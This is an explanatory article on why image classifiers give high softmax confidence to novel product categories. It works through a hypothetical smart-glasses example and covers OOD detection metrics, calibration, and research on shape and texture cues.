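# Why classifier confidence fails on new kinds of product, and how out-of-distribution detection tries to help

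## What a classifier does with a product it has no label for

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one category from a list. Engineers build one by collecting photographs, labeling each with its correct category, and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels. A closed-set classifier assigns every later photograph to a category on that list, whatever it shows. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means methods for flagging inputs that come from a different source than the training data, so that the software can withhold the label or pass the photograph to a person.

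Suppose an online shop trains a network to sort new listings, using photographs of laptops, phones and tablets. Months later, a seller uploads a picture of smart glasses, which have a built-in camera and a small display. The network outputs "phone, 98%". The listing goes into the phone section, and nobody checks it because 98% looks safe.

This example is hypothetical, and the figures given for it below are illustrative. No published study appears to have measured this exact classifier, but mistakes of the same kind are well documented. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) took networks trained on a thousand-category version of ImageNet, a large public image collection, and tested them on photographs that belonged to none of those categories. The networks labeled a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish of an unlisted kind "hammerhead".

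### From pixels to label

The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, 150,528 of them at a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The network has many layers, and each combines the numbers from the layer before using weights set in training. The last hidden layer produces a much shorter list called the feature vector, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Photographs of the same category tend to have similar feature vectors. Training shaped the feature vector to separate laptops, phones and tablets from one another, but did not require it to preserve the differences between a phone and a pair of spectacles.

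The final layer converts the feature vector into three logits, one raw number per category. Suppose the smart glasses get 1.0 for laptop, 6.0 for phone and 1.7 for tablet. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives 0.7%, 98.0% and 1.3%. The program picks the largest, prints "phone", and reports the 98% as its softmax confidence.

The classifier cannot output "none of these". Its final layer has three outputs, one for each label on the list. Softmax makes the three probabilities add up to one, so any probability "phone" loses must go to "laptop" or "tablet". The largest is always at least a third, and even when all three are equal, a program that picks the top label still prints one. Bendale and Boult regard the softmax layer as a significant part of the problem for this reason.

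Adding a fourth category called "other", filled with photographs of miscellaneous objects, can cover only some of the products a classifier has no label for. Bendale and Boult accept that engineers can always include the objects they think of, but nobody can collect examples of every unknown object. If a shop filled its "other" folder before smart glasses went on sale, the folder would contain no photographs of them.

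### A blurred phone, smart glasses and a forest

Photographs can differ from the training data in ways that call for different responses. A classifier should still label a blurred phone "phone". Researchers call this kind of difference, where the category is known but its appearance has changed, covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y the category. Covariate shift changes P(X) but leaves the set of categories the same. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) gives the example of an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate as it ages. The operator wants to know whether the classifier is still as accurate as before, and can pool many pictures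 to find out.

Smart glasses are a semantic shift because the category itself is new. P(Y) changes along with P(X), and every label on the list is wrong. The glasses are also near-OOD because they resemble the known categories, with dark glass, a slim plastic body, a camera lens, and probably the same white studio background. A photograph of a forest is a semantic shift too, but it is far-OOD because it resembles nothing in the training set.

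The boundary between near and far is loose. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first release of what is now the standard benchmark, counted a test set as near if only the categories were new, and as far if the style or subject matter had obviously changed as well. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) still grouped test sets by content for small image collections. ImageNet's thousand categories are too varied for that, so its test sets were grouped by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) still uses the OpenOOD split and describes near inputs as "semantically or visually closer" to the known categories.

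Nearness can also be a matter of degree. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) measures it with the confusion log probability, taken from Winkens and co-authors. This is the logarithm of the average probability that several separately trained classifiers give to a known category when the input is novel. By this measure, smart glasses are nearer to phones when product classifiers give them a higher average probability of being phones.

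From here on, the focus is on cases like the smart glasses, and "OOD input" means an item of a novel category unless stated otherwise. Novel items that resemble a known category are likely to be the hardest to detect, because a detector has only their appearance to work with. The smart glasses, for example, look similar to phones. Techapanurak and Okatani contrast a dog-breed app that receives a picture of a sofa with an insect-recognition system that receives a species missing from its list. The insect is much closer to the training data than the sofa is. Bendale and Boult similarly note that their own method may fail to reject an unlisted species of shark because the classifier's outputs for it are too similar to those for the listed sharks.

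### Adding a score and a threshold

A detector adds the "none of these" answer that the classifier lacks. For each photograph it computes one number, the detector score, which should be high for known categories and low for novel ones. The software keeps the classifier's label if the score is above a threshold and withholds it otherwise. The simplest detector uses the softmax confidence as the score. Raising the threshold catches more novel items but also sends more ordinary phones to a human checker, so a fair comparison between detectors has to consider both effects.

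Two measures dominate the literature, and a toy set of fifteen photographs is enough to compute both.

| Items | Detector scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ten known | 0.999, 0.995, 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.70 (a blurred phone) |
| Five novel | 0.98 (smart glasses), 0.88 (e-reader), 0.75 (smartwatch), 0.60 (desk lamp), 0.40 (forest) |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known item scores higher than a random novel one. Ten known and five novel items make 50 pairs of one known and one novel item. Three known items outscore the smart glasses, eight outscore the e-reader, nine outscore the smartwatch, and all ten outscore both the lamp and the forest. The known item scores higher in 40 of the 50 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC often appears as a percentage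 in papers.

FPR95 is the share of novel items accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known items, so lower is better. With only ten known items, the threshold has to accept all ten, since nine would be 90%. That means lowering it to 0.70 to include the blurred phone. Three of the five novel items (the smart glasses, the e-reader and the smartwatch) also pass at 0.70, so FPR95 is 60%.

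FPR stands for "false positive rate". "Positive" here means "accepted as known", so a false positive is a novel item accepted as known, such as the smart glasses filed under phones. Readers used to smoke alarms or medical tests will expect the reverse. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) and the first OpenOOD release also treat known items as the positives. The second release, by Zhang and colleagues, treats novel items as the positives, so its FPR is the share of known items flagged by mistake when the threshold catches 95% of the novel ones. On the toy set, that threshold would have to be above 0.98, and seven of the ten known items would fall below it, giving an FPR of 70% instead of 60%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

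Both measures leave something out. AUROC can look excellent while the error rate at a usable threshold is poor. Liang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested it on cropped images from another collection. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 95.3%, yet its FPR95 was 34.7%, so more than a third of the novel images passed as known. (Their own detector brought that down to 4.3%.)

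Neither measure accounts for how rare novel items are. Suppose 100 of a shop's 100,000 listings are novel. A threshold that accepts 95% of known items wrongly flags about 5,000 of them, and with an FPR95 of 60% it catches 40 of the novel ones. The human checkers would find one novel product in roughly every 125 flagged photographs.

Replacing the blurred phone in the toy example with a sharp photograph that scores 0.93 lowers FPR95 from 60% to 40% and raises the AUROC to 0.84. Zhang and colleagues tested this effect at scale by adding corrupted, restyled and re-collected pictures of known categories to the ImageNet test. AUROC on near-OOD items fell by more than 10% for most detectors; for softmax confidence it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Detectors meant to respond to new categories evidently also respond to changes in appearance, so they would flag many of a shop's own phones if its photographs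 were poor.

### Where the task comes from

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer is older than deep learning. Neural networks drew attention because they could be highly confident about meaningless inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary algorithms and gradient-based search to construct images that no person could recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, such as white noise labelled as a lion. Because the search was deliberate, these images did not show what happens with inputs that nobody has designed to fool the network.

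Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) took up that question in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and defined the task in its modern form. They asked whether one can predict when a trained classifier will make an error and detect when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They proposed standard tasks and measures, including AUROC, and used softmax confidence as the baseline for other methods to beat.

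One of their experiments used a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network misclassified only 1.69% of the test digits. They then gave it inputs that were not digits.

| Input to the digit classifier | Mean softmax confidence | AUROC against real digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Random uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Printed letters | 92% | 85% |
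| Handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| Black-and-white photographs | 87% | 95% |

The network gave random noise 91% confidence on average, compared with 86% for real digits that it got wrong. The AUROC for the noise was still 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax confidence is misleading when read as a probability of being right, but that it often ranks known inputs above novel ones well enough to be useful. Much of the later work is an attempt to improve that ranking.

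Several neighbouring fields study nearly the same problem under other names, and the survey by Yang and colleagues sorts them by what each requires. Novelty detection only requires deciding whether an item belongs to a new category. Open-set recognition and OOD detection for classifiers also require labelling known items correctly, and the shop needs both. These two fields differ mostly in how researchers build their tests. Open-set researchers split the categories of one collection, training on some and holding back the others, while OOD researchers train on a whole collection and bring in novel items from elsewhere. According to the survey, open-set researchers also discourage using extra training data. The open-set test is arguably the closer match for the smart glasses, since novel products come from the same sellers as known ones and appear in the same kind of photograph.

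### How much harder the near case is

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found signs that novel inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. They trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested it on five it had never seen, and its confidence separated the new subjects from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 75%. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 80% when the novel text came from Twitter but only 61% when it came from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The tagger's mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%. The digit experiment fits this pattern less well, because the handwritten characters look much like digits to a person but were among the easier inputs to separate.

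Techapanurak and Okatani compared irrelevant inputs with novel categories directly. They first trained networks on one subject, such as dogs, food or cars, and tested them on the others. When the networks had prior training on ImageNet, almost every detector scored close to perfect. They then trained on 20 dog breeds and held back five. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 61.1% without the prior training and 88.7% with it. The second figure probably overstates how well the method works, because ImageNet contains 118 dog breeds, including some of the held-back ones. The researchers left this overlap in on purpose to imitate practice. In a similar test on food, they removed the dishes that ImageNet contains, and prior training raised the AUROC only from 82.5% to 84.6%.

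The OpenOOD figures show a similar pattern on ImageNet, where softmax confidence scored 76.0% on near-OOD items and 85.2% on far-OOD items. ASH, a later detector that removes a large portion of the network's late-layer activations before scoring, reached 78.2% and 95.7%. But Zhang and colleagues had sorted the ImageNet test sets by difficulty, so some of the gap between near and far was built in. On CIFAR-10, where they sorted by content, the gap for softmax confidence was under three points. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, softmax confidence scored higher on near items (80.3%) than on far ones (77.8%).

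On ImageNet, switching the detector from softmax confidence to ASH improved detection by about ten points on far items and about two on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect the gap is partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD collections.

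## Why softmax confidence does not measure familiarity

Softmax confidence depends on how far the top logit is ahead of the others, and an unfamiliar object can produce a large lead. Suppose the seller uploads a second photograph of the smart glasses, taken from another angle, and the network computes logits of 6.5 for phone, 2.0 for tablet and 1.0 for laptop. Softmax gives category k, with logit z_k, the probability

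p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

where K is the number of categories. The three exponentials are 665.1, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 98.5% for phone, 1.1% for tablet and 0.4% for laptop.

### What the formula discards

Some simple changes to the logits show what the 98.5% depends on.

| Change to the logits | Phone | Tablet | Laptop | Softmax confidence |
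|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 98.5% |
| Subtract 5 from each | 1.5 | −3.0 | −4.0 | 98.5% |
| Halve each | 3.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 85.5% |
| Double each | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 99.99% |

Subtracting 5 from every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The phone logit is 4.5 above tablet and 5.5 above laptop in each of the first two rows, so the probabilities are the same.

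If a logit is a rough tally of evidence for a category, the first row describes a photograph with a lot of evidence for "phone", and the second describes one with only a little, plus evidence against the other two labels. This difference matters when deciding whether the object is any of the three, but softmax discards the overall level of the logits that distinguishes the two cases. The energy score, a detector covered later, keeps it. However, the level doesn't necessarily measure familiarity. Standard training adjusts the network using only the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly require familiar objects to have higher logits overall. Researchers have to measure whether they do in practice.

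Halving the logits shrinks the gaps between them and lowers the confidence to 85.5%, while doubling them raises it to 99.99%. The label is "phone" every time, so the same ranking of categories can come with almost any confidence above one third, depending on the scale of the logits.

### Why training makes the logits large

Engineers usually train classifiers by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each training photograph is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. Suppose a training photograph of a genuine phone has a logit of 6.5 for the correct category and logits of 2.0 and 1.0 for the others. Doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.015 to 0.00014, although the predicted category was already correct. Enlarging the logits is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss further once a network classifies its training photographs correctly.

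Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, separate the list of logits into a length and a direction. They prove that increasing the length leaves the predicted category unchanged and never lowers its softmax confidence. They also tracked the average length while training a network on CIFAR-10. It grew for CIFAR-10 pictures and also for photographs of house numbers, which the network had never seen. In one of their examples, a known picture and a novel one both receive a confidence of 1.0. (Their remedy, logit normalisation, holds the length constant during training.)

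The logits also grow for new kinds of product because the same weights process every photograph. In a single-layer classifier, doubling the weights to increase the logits for a phone in the training set also doubles the logits for the smart glasses.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that this growth occurs in linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The proof assumes that a straight boundary separates the training categories perfectly and that training includes no penalty on large weights. Under those conditions no finite set of weights minimises the loss, so the weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, they about double between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. Meanwhile, their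 direction settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the categories. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, describes late training as mostly increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

The proof covers deep networks only in a restricted setting, and engineers often add weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. But measurements on deep networks do show very high confidence. *ADS-C* (2026) reports the total probability that image classifiers assigned to all categories except the top one. The median was about 0.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.04% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has twice as many categories, so having more categories evidently doesn't guarantee lower confidence. The Tiny-ImageNet classifier had already been trained on other images, and the paper attributes its higher confidence to the quality of the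 model.

### Which known category, and whether it is known at all

The 98% on the original smart glasses listing is best read as a conditional probability: the chance that the object is a phone, given that it is a laptop, phone or tablet. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, write this condition out explicitly. For a photograph x,

P(phone | known, x) = P(phone and known | x) / P(known | x)

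Suppose the smart glasses have only a 10% chance of belonging to any known category, and a 9.8% chance of being a phone. Dividing 0.098 by 0.10 gives a confidence of 0.98. A clear photograph of a real phone can get the same confidence. (Hsu and colleagues use 0.09 and 0.1, which give 0.9.)

| | P(phone and known) | P(known) | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses | 0.098 | 0.10 | 98% |
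| Real phone | 0.979 | 0.999 | 98% |

A shop that sees only the last column can't tell the two apart. It needs one of the other two columns to withhold the label from the smart glasses, but a standard classifier outputs neither. Its training photographs all show known items, so it can't learn from them how P(known) varies. Hsu and colleagues accept that there is no principled way to learn either quantity without novel examples, and that some assumption is needed instead. They build a fraction of this form into the classifier, with one branch for the numerator and another for the denominator. They also note that this structure alone doesn't guarantee that the branches will behave like the two probabilities.

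Even the conditional 98% may be unreliable, because the network got it by extending a pattern from other photographs to this one. If no laptop, phone or tablet ever looks like the smart glasses, the training photographs contain nothing that could confirm or correct the figure.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also argues that uncertainty about which known label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any of them is, and that using one for the other produces errors in both directions. A large phone photographed with nothing to show its size is a known item, but it might get 55% for phone and 45% for tablet, so a detector based on confidence would flag it before the smart glasses. Conversely, the paper describes a classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars, which may confidently label a dog "truck" if some of the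 dog's features happen to match those that separate trucks from cars.

Softmax confidence is much better at finding mistakes among known categories. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a ten-category classifier whose most common errors were confusing cats and dogs. Confidence ranked the errors better than a score based on distances between feature vectors, and adding the distance score to the confidence signals made the ranking worse. A shop that replaced confidence with a novelty detector might therefore get worse at catching tablets filed under phones. It probably needs one score for mistakes among known categories and another for new kinds of product.

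### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace any negative number with zero and leave the rest alone. They prove that if every number in almost any input is multiplied by α, the network's softmax confidence in some category approaches 100% as α grows without limit.

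The proof relies on the fact that such a network computes a piecewise linear function. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, every logit changes linearly with the input. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of regions. In region l, the logits for an input x are V_l x + a_l, where V_l is a table of weights with one row per category and a_l is a list of constants. The argument then has three steps.

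1. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in it never leaves it. A ray from the origin can therefore cross each region only once, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one and stay there.
2. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. One category has the highest rate, except for a negligible set of directions in which two categories tie.
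3. The leading category's gap over every other one keeps growing in proportion to α, so the other exponentials become negligible and the confidence approaches 100%.

Suppose the logits rise by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for every unit of α, and all the constants are zero. The confidence is 49% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

The theorem requires that no region's table contains two identical rows, because the gap between the logits of those two categories would never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that normally trained networks should satisfy. The network's logits must also be made of straight-line pieces. Convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual forms of pooling meet this condition, but smooth activation functions do not. Dividing the logits by a fixed number doesn't remove the problem, since a larger α makes up for it. Radial basis function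 networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples, do avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all categories once the input is far enough from all the stored examples.

None of this explains the classifier's confidence on the smart glasses. The theorem describes what happens as α grows without limit, so it does not give the confidence at α = 1, which is the original photograph. Pixel values also have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. If the glasses were photographed against a pure white background, some pixels are already at the maximum, and any α above 1 would push them outside the permitted range. The photograph also resembles the training photographs in most visible respects, whereas the theorem concerns inputs far along a ray.

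In their experiments, they multiplied pictures of random noise by the smallest factor α that gave 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values back to the normal range. Depending on the training dataset, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped pictures still received more than 95% confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median α was 8.1. At that α, about 88% of the values in uniform noise would be clipped to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with coloured specks. Valid images can therefore produce the same kind of failure, but these look nothing like the photos in a product listing.

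### Why calibration does not help

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(predicted label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier departs from this ideal. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the error was 16.53%.

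They found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with less weight decay, though they don't claim to have shown that these factors cause poor calibration. Their training curves are consistent with the explanation that logits keep growing. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the probabilities it assigned got worse, as measured by cross-entropy loss on the same images.

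Temperature scaling worked best of the remedies tested on the image collections. It divides every logit by one number T, chosen so that the probabilities fit the labels of held-out photographs as well as possible. Halving the logits in the example is temperature scaling with T = 2. The predicted labels stay the same, and on the 110-layer network the calibration error dropped from 16.53% to 1.26%.

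Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test photographs all come from the same distribution, but the smart glasses come from a different one. Suppose a calibrated shop classifier labels 1,000 listings of known products with 98% confidence and gets 980 right. If it then labels 50 listings of smart glasses with the same confidence, it gets all 50 wrong because it has no correct label for them. Its accuracy at that confidence falls to 980 out of 1,050, or 93.3%.

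Better calibration on laptops, phones and tablets can't rule out high confidence on a new kind of product. Two classifiers could give identical probabilities for every known product, yet one could label the smart glasses with 98% confidence and the other with 34%. Their calibration errors on known products would be equal, so the shop couldn't tell which one it has from a test that uses only those products.

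Temperature scaling lowers the classifier's confidence on real phones as well as on the glasses. With only two categories, it can't change how items rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With three or more, the ranking can change, and some detectors use this.

Calibration can fail even when a correct label exists. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and co-authors found that calibration degrades under dataset shift even where the model keeps some of its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that even after temperature scaling had removed the models' general over- or underconfidence, calibration error tended to rise under distribution shift for all the models studied.

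### Why confidence still separates many novel inputs

Softmax confidence usually detects novel items much better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 50%. Researchers have criticised it for years, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects a page of their criticisms. Several claim that it can't represent a model's ignorance at all, which isn't strictly true given its detection performance. Hein and colleagues measured the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on several kinds of image.

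| Images shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Mean softmax confidence | AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images (known) | 94.9% | – |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 87.2% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 82.7% |

As in Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, the novel images get high confidence, but the known ones usually score even higher. If most real phones score above 99.9%, a score of 98.5% is low for a phone, even though it looks high.

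Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) try to explain this in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They cite AUROCs of 75% to 99% for softmax confidence, and note that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only one to five points. Both parts of their explanation concern the feature vector and the final layer that turns it into logits.

That layer has one list of weights per category, which we can picture as an arrow in the space of feature vectors. Apart from a small constant, a category's logit is the length of its arrow times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Pearce and colleagues found that the arrows in trained networks have similar lengths and spread out almost evenly. With three categories, an even spread puts them 120 degrees apart. Known items cluster around their own category's arrow, leaving large regions between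 the clusters where confidence is low.

One experiment tested whether this layout matters by training small networks on three handwritten digits, with the arrows either fixed in various positions or left free to train. Pictures of clothing served as the novel items. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the networks with evenly spread or trainable arrows reached a high AUROC on the clothing.

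The layout helps only if novel items land outside the clusters. Pearce and colleagues argue that they often do, because training makes a deep network's later layers filter the input for features that distinguish the known categories. An image of a forest has few of the features that separate phones from tablets, and those it has are unlikely to occur in the usual combinations. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter and to point less directly along any arrow.

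They condense the idea into one formula. If s is the length of the feature vector and c is its cosine with the nearest arrow, then

confidence ≈ 1 / [1 + (K − 1) · exp(−s · (1/(K − 1) + c))]

This assumes perfectly spread arrows and an equal angle to all the other categories, so it is more a mental model than a prediction. The results below use three categories and made-up values for s and c.

| Photograph | Length s | Cosine c | Confidence |
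|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 99.5% |
| Forest | 2.0 | 0.5 | 78.7% |
| Smart glasses | 3.5 | 0.9 | 98.5% |

Both factors lower the classifier's confidence on the forest. They hardly lower it on the smart glasses, because dark glass, a slim body and a camera lens could produce nearly the same features as a phone.

Pearce and colleagues also argue that the intuition behind Hein's theorem applies less well to photographs. In a two-dimensional plot, the obvious way to make an outlier is to multiply a training example's values by a large number, and softmax confidence fails badly on such outliers. But unfamiliar photographs are rarely scaled-up versions of familiar ones, and a network can filter a photograph far more than a pair of numbers.

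### When the filter fails

The same study tried to estimate how much each cause contributes to the remaining errors. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five small image collections in turn, using the other four as novel inputs each time. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure closely related to softmax confidence, reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. They then fitted a statistical model to the feature vectors of the training images and scored each input by how probable its feature vector was under that model, which raised the average to 92.6%.

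The paper attributes the gain of 4.2 points to cases where softmax gives high confidence to feature vectors unlike any from training, or where ambiguous known items get low confidence and can be mistaken for novel ones. It attributes the 7.4 points still missing to feature overlap, where known and novel inputs have similar feature vectors. That figure depends on how good the statistical model is, since any loss caused by flaws in the model is also counted as overlap. These figures are averages, and overlap accounted for 1.5 points in a network trained on pictures of clothing but 17.5 in one trained on CIFAR-100.

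Overlap is the more worrying cause for the shop. If the smart glasses and a phone have the same feature vector, they have the same logits, and no score computed from the feature vectors or logits can separate them. Li and colleagues produced a similar case by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and their feature vectors overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between feature vectors reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The filtering that helps with forests can also remove the details that distinguish smart glasses from phones.

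Pearce and colleagues found that prior training on ImageNet almost eliminated overlap, with softmax entropy averaging 99.5%. But their novel inputs came from unrelated subjects, such as flowers for a network trained on satellite images, and they warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of novel input. Softmax confidence did much worse on the dog-breed test described earlier, which is a better guide to the smart glasses.

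### What theory can settle

It follows from the softmax formula that confidence does not depend on the overall level of the logits in any network that uses it. We also know without an experiment that calibration on known products leaves confidence on novel ones undetermined. Any link between confidence and familiarity has to come from the features a network learns, and its strength varies. The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested gave Gaussian noise 91% confidence on average, while the one that Hein and colleagues trained gave smoothed noise 46%. Both used the same formula, but the networks and the noise differed.

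Theory shows that 98.5% confidence is possible for the smart glasses, but it doesn't explain why this photograph produces it. The phone logit could be high because of the outline, the dark glass, the lens or the white background. To find out, researchers have to change one of these at a time and measure how the logits change.

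## Experiments on the visual cues behind confident mistakes

The classifier may label the smart glasses "phone" because they are shaped like one. Training makes such mistakes likely because it strengthens whatever features separate laptops, phones and tablets from one another, and a new product that has one of those features gets a higher logit for the matching category. Shape is one of several visible properties, or cues, that can have this effect. Texture, colour and background may matter too, and "shape" can mean the outline of the whole object or a small piece of it, such as a rounded corner.

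At least two parts of smart glasses could mislead the classifier. Their dark, glossy panels with rounded corners might raise the phone logit, and their hinges might raise the laptop logit. No published study appears to have tested either hypothesis. The table below uses invented numbers to split the logits from the original listing into contributions from each part.

| Part of the photograph | Phone | Tablet | Laptop |
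|---|---|---|---|
| Dark panels with rounded corners | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Camera lens | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Hinges | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Covering the panels would lower the confidence from 98% to 86%, covering the camera lens would lower it to 89%, and covering both would lower it to 45%. An experimenter who covered only one part at a time would therefore underestimate their combined effect. Covering the hinges would raise the confidence slightly, to 98.6%, because they count in favour of "laptop". In a real network the contributions rarely add up this neatly, since the effect of one part can depend on what surrounds it.

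### Shape against texture

Most of the evidence on cues comes from networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet's own categories. Geirhos and co-authors (2019) started the main dispute with pictures whose shape and texture suggest different labels, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. They made these with style transfer, a technique that repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another. People mostly labelled the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, mostly used texture.

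Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same 1,200 images to find out where this preference comes from. They measured it as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, gave the shape's label for 11.7% of the images and the texture's label for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. This calculation excludes the other 40% of the images, for which the network gave neither label.

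If a shop's classifier had the same preference, it would rely more on the dark glass of the smart glasses than on their shape. But the preference depends heavily on how engineers train the network. They usually train on random crops that can be as small as 8% of the photograph, and a crop that small often cuts off the object's outline. Training ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its shape bias to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

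Hermann and colleagues also trained networks directly on pictures with conflicting cues, and the networks learned to label by shape at least as easily as by texture. One test used large letters (the shape) made of small copies of a different letter (the texture), so that the two cues were equally complex. The design of these networks does not seem to prevent them from using shape. Two shops could train the same network design differently and get the same wrong label for different reasons.

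The background in the test images also matters. Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the knife. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the background to white in steps, which makes the images more like catalogue photographs. They gave each network three pictures at a time: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape, and one with its texture. They counted a trial as a choice for shape if the anchor's feature vector was closer to that of the shape match than to that of the texture match.

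ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials with the original backgrounds, but slightly preferred shape on pure white. Vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials. Part of the change could have been an artefact, because the anchor and its shape match covered exactly the same pixels, and even an untrained ResNet-50 preferred shape. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, the results varied more, but every network still chose shape more than half the time.

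A white studio background therefore makes it more plausible that shape misleads the shop's classifier. Two of the other findings make it less plausible. The preference for shape weakened as the objects got larger, possibly because more of the texture was visible. It was also weaker for unfamiliar shapes, and some networks preferred texture when those shapes were large. Smart glasses have an unfamiliar shape, and they probably appear large in product photos because sellers tend to fill the frame.

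### Removing one cue at a time

A network can prefer texture when texture and shape conflict and still depend on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured this dependence by weakening one cue and recording how much accuracy remained. They also object to the images in the earlier experiment because the transferred texture included colours and fragments of contour. Human participants in that experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

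Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from 16 categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces breaks up the object's outline but leaves many of its parts intact. Using a 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts as well. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges weakens texture, and converting the photograph to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people labelled the same images after seeing each one for a fifth of a second.

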